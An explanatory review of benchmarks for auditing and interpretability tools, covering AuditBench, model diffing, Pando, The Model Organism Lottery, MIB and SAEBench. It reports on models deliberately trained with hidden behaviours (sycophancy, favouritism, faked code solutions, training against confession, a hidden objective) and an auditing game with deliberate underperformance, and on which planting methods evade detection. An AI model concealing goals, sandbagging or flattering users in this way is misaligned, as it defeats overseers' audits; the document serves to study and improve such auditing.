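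On single behaviours, a white-box tool can still work much better than chat alone. One document model expresses scepticism about AI regulation when a conversation turns to specific laws. The agent found this in one of 16 audits by chatting, in eight with the SAE and in 14 with an activation oracle, but in 15 with scaffolded prefilling and 15 with scaffolded text completion. No white-box tool helped the agent find the favouritism towards Anthropic researchers. Scaffolded user sampling revealed it in 14 or 15 of 16 audits on the models with the milder training, because the models wrote messages from users who claimed to work at Anthropic, and the agent then tested how the models treated such users.

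### Accurate evidence that the agent doesn't use

Sheshadri and colleagues also tested the tools without the agent. They gave each tool's output directly to a language model, which made ten guesses at the behaviour, and had another model judge whether single outputs were strong evidence of it. Tools that did well in these tests often failed to help the agent. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap and found three causes for it.

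Agents often don't use a useful tool. In two thirds of the audits where the agent had unscaffolded text completion, it never used the tool. Agents with this version succeeded only about 15% of the time on behaviours that the scaffolded version reliably brought out in document models. The scaffolding helps by doing the repetitive work of writing varied prompts.

A tool can also distract the agent using it. With Petri's summaries, the agent found the planted behaviour in 41 of 64 audits of models that agree with users who are wrong, compared with 17 by chat alone. But for models that withhold information to protect animals, it found the behaviour in only 37 audits, compared with 60 by chat alone. Agents that read the summaries questioned the model about a third as often, and half of them pursued ideas from Petri, such as self-preservation, that were unrelated to the planted behaviour. Honesty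 steering made models report faults they didn't have, which the agent then investigated.

Finally, the agent may see the evidence and draw the wrong conclusion. On the model that fakes programming solutions, the SAE showed latents for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems. The agent then asked general questions about puzzles and code but never checked for faked solutions.

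A low score on AuditBench can therefore come from the tool, the agent or the way the tool presents its results. Sheshadri and colleagues expect the choice of scaffolding to matter less as agents become more capable. Until then, anyone who tests a tool with an agent should also report how informative the tool's output is without the agent, because a tool that provides no evidence needs a different fix from one whose evidence the agent doesn't use.

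### Comparing a model with its original

Auditors who have the model from before fine-tuning can look for what changed, which researchers call model diffing. *SVD on weight differences for model auditing* applies this to AuditBench. Fine-tuning changes a weight matrix by some amount Δ*W*, and singular value decomposition writes the change as a sum of simple parts in order of size:

Δ*W* = σ₁*u*₁*v*₁ᵀ + σ₂*u*₂*v*₂ᵀ + …

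The method keeps only the largest part for each matrix. If that part carries the planted behaviour and the smaller parts carry the training against confession, the reduced model should talk about itself. When asked about a quirk it would normally avoid mentioning, the reduced version of the model that favours Anthropic researchers described being too agreeable with people from prestigious institutions.

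GPT-5 read the answers to 15 such questions and made ten guesses. It found the behaviour in 85–98% of cases on document models but only 18–38% on transcript models. These figures aren't directly comparable with the earlier ones, because the investigator was a different model and the method needs the original weights. The explanation for the success is also untested. On the 2025 model with the hidden objective, the method with one part per matrix found none of the 52 errors. With three parts, three of its ten guesses were right and it mentioned reward models.

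*Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* compares a method that reads weights with a black-box method called adversarial decoding, which generates text by exaggerating the differences between two models' predictions. Both methods did about equally well on AuditBench, so reading weights may not have been necessary. Adversarial decoding also works without the original model, using a reference model with a prompt about safety instead.

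*Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) reports similar success using only predictions on other fine-tuned models. The method runs the original and fine-tuned models on ordinary web text to find the tokens that the fine-tuned model most often scores higher than the original does. A model trained on documents about baking, for example, may give "cake" a higher score in unrelated text. The method found more relevant tokens than one that compares activations, however much ordinary text the researchers had mixed into the fine-tuning data. On models with many planted biases, a single pass found tokens related to about a third of the biases.

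Sometimes a diffing tool finds differences but not the intended one. *Building and evaluating model diffing agents* reports this result for its agents on a model with a secret behaviour, and attributes the failure to the model. That explanation can be right, since several AuditBench models failed the stricter check. But researchers should check the behaviour before they run the tool, or they could attribute any failure of the tool to the model.

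### Decision rules over ten named fields

In AuditBench, a judge decides whether a description in words matches the planted behaviour. *Pando* allows more exact scoring because its 720 models follow precise rules. Each is a version of Gemma-2-2B that answers a yes-or-no question, such as whether to buy a car, based on ten named fields, such as brand, colour and price. Five fields have two possible values and five are whole numbers. Each model's rule is a random decision tree that tests one to four of the fields.

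Suppose a tree of depth two first tests whether the car is new. For a new car, the answer is yes if the price is at most $60,000. For a used car, it is yes if the price is at most $45,000. A white used car with 300 horsepower costs $50,000:

1. The car is used, so the $45,000 limit applies.
2. The price is above the limit, so the answer is no.
3. If the car were new, the answer would be yes. If it stayed used but cost $40,000, the answer would also be yes.
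4. Changing the colour, the horsepower or any of the other six fields has no effect at any price, because the tree never tests them.

The only relevant fields are therefore condition and price. A tool that highlights horsepower is wrong, even though horsepower may seem like a sensible reason to buy a car.

This is the answer key for the rule, but researchers still have to confirm that the model follows the rule. *Pando* kept only models with more than 95% accuracy on new inputs. If new and used cars in the example were equally common and prices were spread evenly from $5,000 to $100,000, a model that ignored the condition would have to guess for the 16% of cars priced between the two limits. It would be right about 92% of the time and fail the filter. With limits only $5,000 apart, such a model could reach 97% and pass, so the answer key is less certain for fields that rarely change the answer.

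The models also differ by design in how they explain their answers. A third learned to give the true reason after each answer, a third to give a false reason based on fields that the rule doesn't use, and a third to give no reason. The investigator, GPT-5.1, gets ten random inputs with the model's answers, plus one tool's output on the same inputs, and infers a rule. GPT-4.1 then applies the rule to 90 other inputs. In the baseline, the investigator gets the ten examples without a tool's output.

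The table shows the share of the model's answers that the inferred rules predicted correctly, with 90% margins of about two points either way.

| Information added to the ten examples | No reasons | True reasons | False reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| The model's stated reason | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| RelP | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
| Plain gradient | 77.9% | 75.8% | 77.6% |
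| SAE | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% |
| Logit lens | 74.6% | 72.8% | 75.5% |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3% | 70.7% | 75.5% |

Only the two gradient methods beat the baseline in all three groups. They measure how strongly each field affects the difference between the model's scores for "yes" and "no". One of them, RelP, uses modified rules for passing the gradient back through the network. The other white-box tools did not reliably improve on the baseline. When the model gave its true reasons, asking it for them worked better than any of the tools.

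Prediction accuracy understates how much RelP helped. For models that give no reasons, the F1 between the fields named in the inferred rule and the true fields was 78% with RelP and 62% without it. For trees of depth four, the F1 was 57% with RelP and 34% without it, but predictions improved by less than four points. Such a tree has 15 tests, and ten examples are too few to work out their thresholds, even if the right fields are known.

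An analysis of 80 car models suggests why the other tools failed. Whether a field was in the rule explained 56% of the variation in RelP's scores but only 2% of the variation in the logit lens's scores, which depended mostly on which field was being scored. For example, the logit lens showed that the model was processing a price, but not whether the price affected the decision.

### The case for a black-box baseline

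A user with an SAE predicts three quarters of a *Pando* model's answers, but does just as well without it. Without that baseline, the SAE would appear to work. The hidden-objective audit also lacked a baseline until Anthropic tried semantic search. In *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026), an improved baseline that uses only a language model found differences between models about as well as an SAE-based method did.

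*Pando* includes a proof of how much a tool can add. Let *D* be the ten examples, *V* the model's stated reason, *W* the tool's output, *X* a new input and *Y* the model's answer to it. Then the best possible accuracy with the tool exceeds the best possible accuracy without it by at most

√(½ *I*(*Y*; *W* | *D*, *V*, *X*)),

where *I* is the information that *W* provides about *Y* beyond what *D*, *V* and *X* already do. If that information is 0.02 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits), the tool can add at most ten percentage points. If it is zero, the tool can add nothing.

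The makers infer that any improvement must come from new information, but the proof covers only perfect predictors, which GPT-5.1 is not. A simple program that takes a majority vote among decision trees consistent with the ten examples predicted 77.1% of the answers on models without reasons, compared with 75.0% for the GPT-5.1 baseline. On models that give false reasons it reached 78.5%, almost the same as RelP. The program has an advantage because it considers only trees, and the rule is a tree, but its results still show that GPT-5.1 leaves information in the examples unused. A white-box tool could therefore raise the score just by helping GPT-5.1 use the examples, without adding new information.

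How many queries the baseline should have depends on what the test is for. *Pando* gives both sides the same ten examples to test whether a tool adds information. It criticises AuditBench for not limiting the agent's questions, which may let the agent draw out the behaviour by conversation alone. But a real auditor can usually ask as many questions as time permits, so AuditBench's comparison is the relevant one for auditors. A tool that adds information when only ten examples are available could still be redundant in a long audit. In *Pando*, RelP's lead over the baseline on models without true reasons was about ten points with three examples and shrank with more examples.

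### Behaviours that arise by themselves

A tool that finds planted behaviours may not find one that emerged in ordinary training. Narrow fine-tuning can leave unusually clear traces in a network, and how easy a behaviour is to find depends strongly on how researchers planted it. Sheshadri and colleagues name this as a limitation of their models. Diffing tools also need a suitable model to compare with. If a behaviour developed gradually throughout training, an auditor may not have a version from before it appeared.

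Investigators of planted behaviours also know there is something to find. In AuditBench, every model has exactly one planted behaviour and the agent has ten guesses. In a real audit, there could be several faults or none, and a false alarm has consequences. Kocher and colleagues describe an auditing game closer to a real audit, in which two of five models deliberately underperformed on certain tasks and the other three were harmless decoys. The auditors classified only one of the five correctly.

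AuditBench can penalise a tool for finding a natural behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues did not remove the quirks that Llama already had, so the agent may report a real problem that isn't in the answer key. They could reduce this risk by auditing the original Llama in the same way and checking the reports that recur. This would also show how often a tool flags a problem in a model with no planted behaviour.

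## How the planting method changes what tools find

In AuditBench, the investigator did much better on models that learned a behaviour from documents than on models that learned the same behaviour from transcripts. A tool's success on a planted behaviour may therefore depend as much on how researchers planted it as on the tool.

### A constant shift on unrelated text

The usual way to plant a behaviour is narrow fine-tuning, further training on data about a single subject. With 40,000 documents about baking cakes, every example pushes the model in the same direction, and the model can lower its training error by treating all text as if it were about cakes. *Narrow finetuning is different* (Cloud and Slocum, 2025) points out that the training error doesn't measure most of the model's behaviour outside the narrow data, so that behaviour can change in unintended ways. In ordinary training on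 a broad mixture of text, a constant bias towards cakes would raise the error on everything else.

Averaging makes such a bias easy to find. Let δ(*x*) = *h*_ft(*x*) − *h*_base(*x*) be the difference between the fine-tuned model's activations and the original's on a text *x*. Suppose δ(*x*) = *c* + *r*(*x*), where *c* is the same for every text and *r*(*x*) varies around zero. Averaging δ(*x*) over 10,000 independent texts shrinks the *r*(*x*) term to about a hundredth of its usual size and leaves *c* unchanged.

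Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, looked for this shift in 33 models of 1 to 32 billion parameters, all with planted behaviours. Most had learned false facts from synthetic documents. Others gave harmful advice or hinted at a secret word, and one had acquired a preference for cats after training only on number sequences. At each of the first five token positions, the researchers averaged the activation differences across 10,000 web texts. They turned these averages into words with methods such as Patchscope, which inserts an average into a prompt and records which tokens the model predicts next. At the best of the five positions, 20% to 80% of Patchscope's top 20 tokens were relevant to the fine-tuning data. Steering with the average also revealed what had been planted. When the researchers steered the cat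 model and asked it for a joke about a barista and a physicist, it began to write about cat coffee.

An agent based on GPT-5 received these activation results and could send each model five prompts. It identified the broad subject of the fine-tuning for 91% of the models, compared with 39% for an agent that had 50 prompts but no activation results. It earned one of the top two grades, which required specific details, for 30% of the models, compared with 1% for the agent without activation results.

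Two further experiments suggest that the trace comes from narrow training. Broad fine-tuning, the kind that turns a language model into a chatbot, left little or no trace. Minder and colleagues also compared ten of the planted models with the version from before chatbot training. The agent did about as well as it had earlier, so the effects of narrow training stood out even among the changes from chatbot training.

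They also tested whether the shift is a form of overfitting. While the fine-tuned model processed a text, they replaced the part of its activations along the average difference with the original model's values. This made predictions on the fine-tuning data worse in all three models tested. On ordinary text, predictions improved for Qwen and Llama, as expected if the shift helps only with the narrow fine-tuning data. Gemma's predictions became slightly worse, but replacing other directions also disrupted Gemma, so this result is hard to interpret.

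### Mixing in other data

If narrow data cause the shift, adding unrelated text should reduce it. Minder and colleagues kept 40,000 documents about false facts and added up to 80,000 ordinary web texts. Adding one web text for every ten documents made the traces much weaker. With equal amounts of each, the agent's average grade no longer exceeded 2 out of 5, the grade for naming only the broad subject.

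The added text also weakened the planted beliefs, most of all in Llama, where the trace had almost vanished at the smallest dose. A tool might therefore fail on a mixed model either because the trace is gone or because the behaviour is weaker. To separate the two explanations, researchers need models that show the behaviour equally strongly and differ only in how they acquired it.

### Seven ways to plant the same behaviour

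Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues trained such models to show three harmless behaviours for *The Model Organism Lottery*, first published in July 2026. One model acts on eight false facts about cakes, such as that they should bake at 450°F and contain a quarter of a cup of vanilla extract. Another favours Italian dishes in conversations about food, and the third brings up submarines in conversations about the military.

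The base models were OLMo-2-1B, whose makers publish all its training data, and Google's gemma-3-1b-it. Each has about a billion parameters. Several of the training methods use direct preference optimisation (DPO), in which a model sees two answers to the same prompt and learns to make the preferred one more likely relative to the rejected one. Developers commonly use DPO near the end of a chatbot's training. The seven methods are:

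- Integrated DPO repeats OLMo's original preference training on about 378,000 pairs of answers, but with less than 2.5% of the data altered or added to favour the behaviour.
- Post-hoc DPO trains the finished model on a separate set of pairs in which the preferred answer shows the behaviour.
- Post-hoc DPO with mixing adds an equal number of unrelated pairs.
- Transcript training teaches the finished model to imitate conversations that show the behaviour.
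- Transcript training with mixing adds an equal number of ordinary conversations.
- Document training uses texts such as news articles and advertisements that convey the behaviour indirectly.
- Document training with mixing adds an equal number of ordinary web texts.

Combining three behaviours, two base models and seven methods gives 42 models. Another 14 repeat the OLMo cake models with the training data in two other orders, and five more are submarine models with newly generated data, for a total of 61.

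The researchers then used these models as teachers in distillation, where a student model learns to imitate a teacher's answers. For each behaviour and base model there were eight teachers: the seven trained models and an ordinary model with the behaviour written into its prompt. Each teacher had two students, one of which also learned from the teacher's answers to unrelated questions, making 96 students in total. Teacher and student always had different base models, because a student that shares its teacher's base model can pick up the teacher's traits even from data unrelated to them.

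### Equal strength, within limits

Szablewski and colleagues measured strength as the share of answers to 435 relevant prompts that showed the behaviour, as judged by a language model. They adjusted the learning rate and the amount of training until the versions of each behaviour matched. On the test prompts, the trained models in the main comparison were within six percentage points of the integrated one, except for the two OLMo cake models trained on documents. Those two showed the false facts in 24.4% and 23.4% of answers, against 30.6% for the integrated model. Each figure has a standard error of about two points.

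A difference of six percentage points matters more for a rare behaviour than for a common one. The OLMo submarine models were closely matched, mentioning submarines in 75–81% of answers. The OLMo models that prefer Italian food showed the preference in only 9.2% to 14.5% of answers, compared with 3% for the original model, so the increase was almost twice as large in the strongest version as in the weakest. The matching was also looser in some of the extra experiments. In one repetition of the cake models, the rate was 33.6% for integrated DPO and 24.1% for mixed post-hoc DPO.

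A model that brings up submarines in every conversation would be easy to catch without any tool, so Szablewski and colleagues also tested the models on 1,000 unrelated prompts. The trained models in the main comparison showed their behaviour on at most 1% of these. The researchers also had a language model read ordinary outputs and try to guess the behaviour. It had some success with the OLMo submarine models trained on documents, so they left these models, their Gemma counterparts and their students out of the main results.

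### Results for four tools

Activation oracles, steering and the logit lens were also among AuditBench's tools. Here, they and the Jacobian lens worked on the difference in activations between a model and its ancestor, the version from before the planting. A language model that didn't know the planted behaviour tried to guess it from the oracles' descriptions, or by comparing normal answers with answers steered by the average activation difference. The logit lens score was the total probability of relevant tokens among the top 100. The Jacobian lens works like the logit lens but corrects for how representations change from layer to layer.

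The table gives the logit lens scores for the OLMo models, as percentages with standard errors, at whichever of three layers scored highest.

| Training method | Cake facts | Italian food | Submarines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated DPO | 0.20 ± 0.02 | 2.4 ± 0.2 | 3.4 ± 0.2 |
| Post-hoc DPO | 0.07 ± 0.01 | 0.88 ± 0.07 | 20.8 ± 1.3 |
| Post-hoc DPO, mixed | 0.03 ± 0.01 | 1.9 ± 0.1 | 9.5 ± 0.6 |
| Transcripts | 0.04 ± 0.01 | 0.09 ± 0.02 | 68.7 ± 6.0 |
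| Transcripts, mixed | 0.012 ± 0.004 | 0.10 ± 0.03 | 16.2 ± 2.3 |
| Documents | 2.4 ± 0.4 | 0.04 ± 0.01 | Left out |
| Documents, mixed | 2.1 ± 0.2 | 0.12 ± 0.02 | Left out |

Among the submarine models, the score for plain transcript training is 20 times the score for integrated DPO, although the two models mention submarines about equally often. No method gives the highest scores for every behaviour. Document training, for example, gives the highest scores for cakes but some of the lowest for Italian food. Many of the low scores are no higher than noise, which Szablewski and colleagues estimated by scoring models for a behaviour those models don't have. The standard errors cover only variation between positions in the text, so they don't show how much the scores might change if the models were retrained.

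The choice of layer can reverse the ranking of the models. The submarine model trained on plain transcripts has the highest score of the five in the last layer but the lowest, 0.3%, one layer earlier, where post-hoc DPO has the highest, 10.1%. The Jacobian lens gave similar results, partly because it is identical to the logit lens in the last layer.

Activation oracles and steering give more similar results on the integrated models, which scored roughly lowest or second-lowest for every behaviour and both base models. Activation oracles led to the right behaviour in 10.8% of cases on integrated models, compared with 41.1% on trained models in general. For Italian food, the integrated model has the highest logit lens score in the table, which appears to contradict this pattern. But that score comes from the middle layer, where an appendix to *The Model Organism Lottery* puts all the Italian-food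 scores at or below the noise level.

The tools depended heavily on comparison with the ancestor. Without it, no OLMo model's logit lens score reached 0.1%. The earlier, 54-model version of *The Model Organism Lottery* included sparse autoencoders (SAEs) among its four tools, but a later version moved them to an appendix. In the SAE test, only one of 12 Gemma models scored above the noise on unrelated prompts, and only barely. The test used a single ready-made SAE on one small model, so it is weak evidence about SAEs in general.

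### Students that are harder to read than their teachers

Distillation lowered the scores further. Activation oracles found the behaviour in 16.3% of cases on students of trained teachers. The result depended on how the teacher had learned:

| Models tested | Success of activation oracles |
|---|---|
| All trained models | 41.1% |
| Integrated DPO models | 10.8% |
| Students of transcript teachers | 28.9% |
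| Students of document teachers | 21.7% |
| Students of post-hoc DPO teachers | 6.0% |
| Students of integrated DPO teachers | 4.8% |

The last two figures are close to what noise alone could produce, since the upper estimate of this tool's noise reached 6.4% in the middle layer.

Szablewski and colleagues suggest that a model trained directly on artificial data picks up the data's unnatural style, while a student sees only the teacher's ordinary style. They did not test this explanation. The students of prompted teachers were also relatively easy for tools to read, so distillation doesn't always hide a behaviour. But some of those students showed the behaviour on up to 3.2% of unrelated prompts or revealed it in their normal answers, which makes their scores hard to compare with the rest.

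Distillation lets benchmark builders use less compute than integrated training. Fine-tuning a finished model took about half an hour on one A100 GPU, whereas an integrated run took about four hours on four H100s and needs open training data.

### Trends that did not hold

Mixing in unrelated data had no consistent effect when the models showed the behaviour equally strongly. In eight comparisons with activation oracles on OLMo, it clearly lowered accuracy twice, clearly raised it twice and made little difference four times. Minder and colleagues found a reliable reduction with far less added data. Part of that reduction may have come from weaker beliefs, but the two experiments also differed in their tools and amount of training. To make the behaviour equally strong, Szablewski and colleagues sometimes had to train the mixed models for longer or at a higher learning rate, which could leave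 other traces. About 36% of their source of unrelated conversations consisted of duplicates.

The ranking of the training methods often changed with the base model. It was similar on OLMo and Gemma for Italian food but quite different for cakes. Szablewski and colleagues also generated new training examples for the submarine models, and the resulting models were mostly harder to read than the originals. They describe the two sets as equally strong, but rates in the new set ranged from 67.8% to 80.7%, so strength could explain some of the differences within that set.

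Changing the order of a model's training data made little difference to the tools' scores. This is some evidence that the gaps between methods aren't random, but the researchers repeated the training only for the cake models, where most tools scored so close to zero that their results had little room to vary.

### Models damaged by their training

A planted model can show the right behaviour but otherwise be a poor chatbot. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, examined 19 of the released OLMo models for such damage. Two cake models showed the false facts equally often, but one answered ordinary questions by repeating itself. They also reran the logit lens and activation oracles. The logit lens worked better on models that had stayed closer to the original. Its performance correlated with the models' scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge (0.76), and with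 the quality of their chat answers (0.61).

Crude training can make tools look too good by leaving a readable trace, but it can also make a tool look worse by damaging the model. The correlations come from 19 models with only three behaviours, so they may partly reflect which behaviour a model has. In a larger experiment, Wang and colleagues retrained 80 of the *Pando* models with DPO. The original models' reasoning had become easy to tell apart from the base model's, and retraining reversed much of this change. The logit lens improved most on the models whose general abilities recovered most, so its poor results in *Pando* may be partly due to the test models.

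Wang and colleagues recommend DPO over imitation training, and advise against mixing in chat data without checking the effect. Among the OLMo models, those trained on transcripts mixed with ordinary conversations had lost chat quality. The duplicates may have contributed to that. Minder and colleagues had advised mixing in as much unrelated data as the behaviour survives, so the two recommendations pull in different directions. Wang and colleagues suggest averaging the weights of the planted model with the original's instead:

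*W* = (1 − *q*)*W*₀ + *qW*_planted.

Setting *q* = 1 leaves the planted model unchanged, and *q* = 0 removes the behaviour completely. A value in between repairs some of the damage but usually weakens the behaviour, so its strength has to be measured again after merging.

Their study is the most direct follow-up to *The Model Organism Lottery* so far. But it reuses the released models, so it doesn't test whether another group would get the same differences by training its own.

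### Harder to read is not the same as more realistic

The integrated method has a better claim to realism than post-hoc training because the model learns the behaviour during a normal stage of training, among hundreds of thousands of unrelated examples. The tools' low scores on these models don't strengthen that claim, because nobody knows how easy naturally acquired faults are to detect. A model whose fault no tool can find could be as unrepresentative as one whose fault is obvious. Distilled models are useful as hard test cases, but they have not been shown to resemble models with natural faults either.

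Szablewski and colleagues say that integrated training doesn't fully solve the problem, and they expect fully realistic methods to give significantly different results. Integrated training changes only the preference stage, while a natural fault might begin in pretraining. Gemma's original data are not public, so they had to add an extra round of preference training to the finished model and plant the behaviour there. They also suspect that their models still differ in behaviour in ways a single rate doesn't capture.

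These tests are also limited because they use small models and harmless behaviours. A model with a billion parameters is probably too small for sophisticated deception, and a larger model might represent a hidden goal differently from a harmless preference, such as a taste for Italian food. *Would this change your answer?* (2026), which evaluates explanations of language models' behaviour, also treats it as unclear whether a tool's benefit on planted behaviours carries over to natural ones.

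The main finding holds despite these limits, because one setting in which the planting method changes a tool's score is enough to establish it. But the limits make it impossible to say how large the effect is in bigger models, or which planting method best predicts a tool's performance on a natural fault.

Szablewski and colleagues recommend testing every tool on several behaviours, base models and training methods, including integrated models where feasible and students of DPO teachers. They advise against treating any single model's result as meaningful. They also want benchmark makers to match models on how strongly they show their behaviours, and to report that strength. AuditBench did not match its models on strength, which could partly explain the gap between its document and transcript models.

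A behaviour planted earlier in training is expected to be harder to detect. Researchers could test this with OLMo, whose training data are public from the first stage on, by planting the same behaviour in pretraining and matching its strength to that in the existing models.

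## Ordinary language models, where tests rely on indirect scores

Interpretability tools are meant for language models that learned their abilities in ordinary training, so a collection of test models also needs to include some of these, even though there is no known correct explanation of how they work to check a tool's findings against. Researchers can instead change a model's activations, measure its outputs, and score a tool by how well its findings fit the measurements.

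### Choosing a natural model

Some natural models are much better suited to testing than others:

- Open weights let researchers read and change activations, which every white-box tool requires.
- Open training data let them check whether a pattern that a tool reports was in the text the model learned from.
- Saved checkpoints show when a structure appeared during training. A checkpoint from before the first step is a network that has learned nothing.
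- Training runs with different random seeds show whether a result holds for more than one network.

EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, released the Pythia models in 2023 for interpretability research. They range from 70 million to 12 billion parameters and were trained on the same public text in the same order, and each has 154 checkpoints. PolyPythias, a 2025 extension, adds nine training runs with different random seeds at each of five sizes from 14 to 410 million parameters. The Allen Institute for AI also releases the training data and checkpoints for its OLMo models. OLMo 3, released in November 2025, has versions with 7 and 32 billion parameters and is far more capable than Pythia.

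The model must also be able to do the task. According to *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, GPT-2 small correctly completes 92% of sentences like the one about Mary and John. But it correctly answers only 6% of simple multiple-choice questions about an object's colour and none of the addition problems, so there is no point in looking for an addition circuit in it. The benchmark's other ordinary models are Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B. All four have open weights, but their developers did not release the training data.

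### Scoring a circuit by intervention

*MIB* has one track for tools that find circuits and another for tools that locate a single variable, such as the carried digit in an addition. Both tracks use the Mary-and-John task, arithmetic with numbers of up to two digits, the colour questions and school science questions. Researchers can develop a tool on public examples, but the leaderboards use private ones.

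To score a circuit, the benchmark pairs each prompt with a counterfactual prompt, usually one with a different correct answer. It runs the model on the original prompt but gives everything outside the circuit its activations from the counterfactual prompt. If *m* is the model's preference for the original answer over the counterfactual one, measured as a difference in logits, the circuit's faithfulness is

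*f* = (*m*(circuit) − *m*(empty circuit))/(*m*(whole model) − *m*(empty circuit)).

Suppose the whole model scores "Mary" 3 points higher than "John", and replacing everything makes it score "John" 3 points higher. A circuit that restores a 2.4-point lead for "Mary" has a faithfulness of (2.4 + 3)/(3 + 3) = 0.9.

A larger circuit usually scores higher, so the benchmark measures faithfulness at ten sizes, from 0.1% of the connections to all of them. It then calculates the area under the faithfulness curve, which rewards finding components that help with the task. It also calculates the area between the curve and 1, which is smaller when the circuit imitates the model more closely, including its mistakes. If a circuit leaves out a component that hurts performance, *f* may rise to 1.2, which improves the first measure but worsens the second.

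The table shows the second measure, where 0 is best, for some of the tools. The last column gives the area under the ROC curve on the benchmark's fifth model, the one with a known circuit. For that column, 1 is best and guessing gets 0.5.

| Tool | Mary-and-John, GPT-2 small | Mary-and-John, Qwen | Colour questions, Qwen | Known circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP with integrated gradients, activations | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.81 |
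| EAP with integrated gradients, inputs | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.71 |
| EAP | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.73 |
| Uniform gradient sampling | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.20 | 0.74 |
| Exact patching | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.28 |
| Information flow routes | 0.42 | 0.69 | 0.60 | 0.71 |
| Random scores | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.44 |

One form of EAP with integrated gradients averages gradients between two inputs, and the other averages them between two sets of internal activations. The form that uses inputs did best overall across both measures. Uniform gradient sampling learns which connections to keep. Exact patching replaces one connection at a time and measures the effect, which the EAP methods only estimate. Information flow routes looks for components whose outputs resemble the inputs of later components, without intervening on the model.

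The indirect scores don't agree well with results on the known circuit. Exact patching is the best tool on GPT-2 small but does worse than random scores on the known circuit. *MIB* suggests that this may be because exact patching is so slow that it was run on fewer examples. Information flow routes has poor indirect scores but matches the overall leader on the known circuit. One small network is too little evidence to overturn the ranking, but it is a reason not to treat a good indirect score as proof that a tool found the right connections.

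Part of the disagreement may come from the choice of replacement activations. On GPT-2 small, EAP scored 0.03 when it searched with counterfactual activations and 0.29 when it searched with average activations (lower is better). The benchmark also uses counterfactual activations for scoring, which favours the first version. On the known circuit, where this advantage disappears, the version with averages did slightly better (0.78 against 0.73, where higher is better).

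*Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Seth, Gosalia and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which changing the kind of replacement reversed the ranking of tools. The paper's software therefore scores each circuit with several kinds of replacement and compares it with random circuits of the same size.

### A high score without the main component

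Backup components can also make faithfulness misleading. Suppose that head A adds 4 to the model's preference for the right answer. Head B adds nothing while A works, but adds 3.8 if A's contribution disappears. For simplicity, suppose also that replacing a head's activations removes its contribution, so the empty circuit scores 0.

A tool that removes components in turn, as ACDC does, might accept any removal that costs less than 0.25:

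1. It removes A. B takes over, and the preference falls only from 4 to 3.8, so A stays out.
2. It tries to remove B. The preference would now fall from 3.8 to 0, so B stays in.
3. The final circuit contains B but not A, and its faithfulness is 3.8/4 = 0.95.

The circuit scores almost perfectly, yet it omits the head that produces the entire preference in the intact model and includes one that contributes nothing to it. A necessity test would expose the error, because ablating B in the intact model leaves the preference at 4. Neither of *MIB*'s two areas includes such a test, since both measure only what the circuit can do without the rest of the model.

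### Locating a single variable

In the second track, researchers start with a simple program for the task and claim that certain features in the model's activations encode one of the program's variables. The benchmark tests the claim with interchange interventions. For addition, the program computes a carried digit, which is 1 for 17 + 25 and 0 for 30 + 47. If the program computes 17 + 25 with the carry from 30 + 47, it returns 32 instead of 42. If the claim is right, replacing the corresponding features in the language model with their values from 30 + 47 should have the same effect. The score is the share of swaps after which the model and the program agree, counting only problems that the model normally solves.

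The best method was distributed alignment search, which learns directions in activation space by training on such swaps. For the continent of a city in Gemma, it averaged 75% across layers, compared with 66% for selecting individual neurons, 64% for selecting SAE latents, and 48% for swapping the whole activation vector. For the position of the correct answer in the colour questions, distributed alignment search scored 77%, neurons 63% and SAE latents 51%. Distributed alignment search has an advantage because it learns its directions from the program that also determines the score. The benchmark selected neurons and SAE latents in the same way, so neither had this advantage over the other, and the latents still did no better.

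No method convincingly found the carried digit. Distributed alignment search scored 31% on Gemma, which *MIB* describes as no better than chance, and 54% on Llama. The methods may have missed the variable, perhaps because it isn't stored linearly, or the models may add without carrying. If researchers had trained a network to carry digits, a failure would be evidence against the tool, but in a natural model it could mean that the model doesn't use the proposed algorithm.

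### The eight scores in SAEBench

For sparse autoencoders, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, collected eight kinds of indirect score:

| Score | What researchers measure | What it stands in for |
|---|---|---|
| Loss recovered | How well the model predicts text when the SAE's reconstruction replaces its activations | Keeping the information the model uses |
| Automated interpretability | How well a language model predicts when a latent fires from a description of it | Latents that people can understand |
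| Sparse probing | How well one to five latents reveal a concept, such as a profession | A latent for each concept |
| Absorption | How often a latent for a general concept stays off because a more specific one has taken over | Latents without unexpected gaps |
| RAVEL | Whether changing latents can move Paris to Japan without changing the language spoken there | Separate latents for related facts |
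| Unlearning | Whether suppressing latents lowers scores on biology questions but not on other subjects | Removing chosen knowledge |
| Spurious correlation removal (SCR) | Whether ablating a few latents stops a classifier of professions from relying on gender | Isolating an unwanted concept |
| Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) | Whether ablating the latents for one profession harms only the classifier for that profession | Keeping similar concepts apart |

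Karvonen and colleagues trained over 200 SAEs of seven designs on Gemma-2-2B and Pythia-160M. With 40 to 200 active latents, Matryoshka SAEs generally did best on five scores (absorption, RAVEL, sparse probing, SCR and TPP), although TopK and BatchTopK were better at reconstruction. Wider SAEs scored better on loss recovered and automated interpretability. But most designs scored worse on absorption and SCR as they got wider, while Matryoshka SAEs mostly held steady or improved.

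The advantage on SCR disappeared on Pythia-160M. Karvonen and colleagues think that such a small model represents concepts like professions too weakly for the test to work. A score can therefore depend on the language model as well as on the SAE, so Pythia-160M's small size is a drawback, even though the model is open. Karvonen and colleagues also chose not to combine the eight scores into one, because any weighting would be arbitrary.

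### Testing the scores on synthetic data

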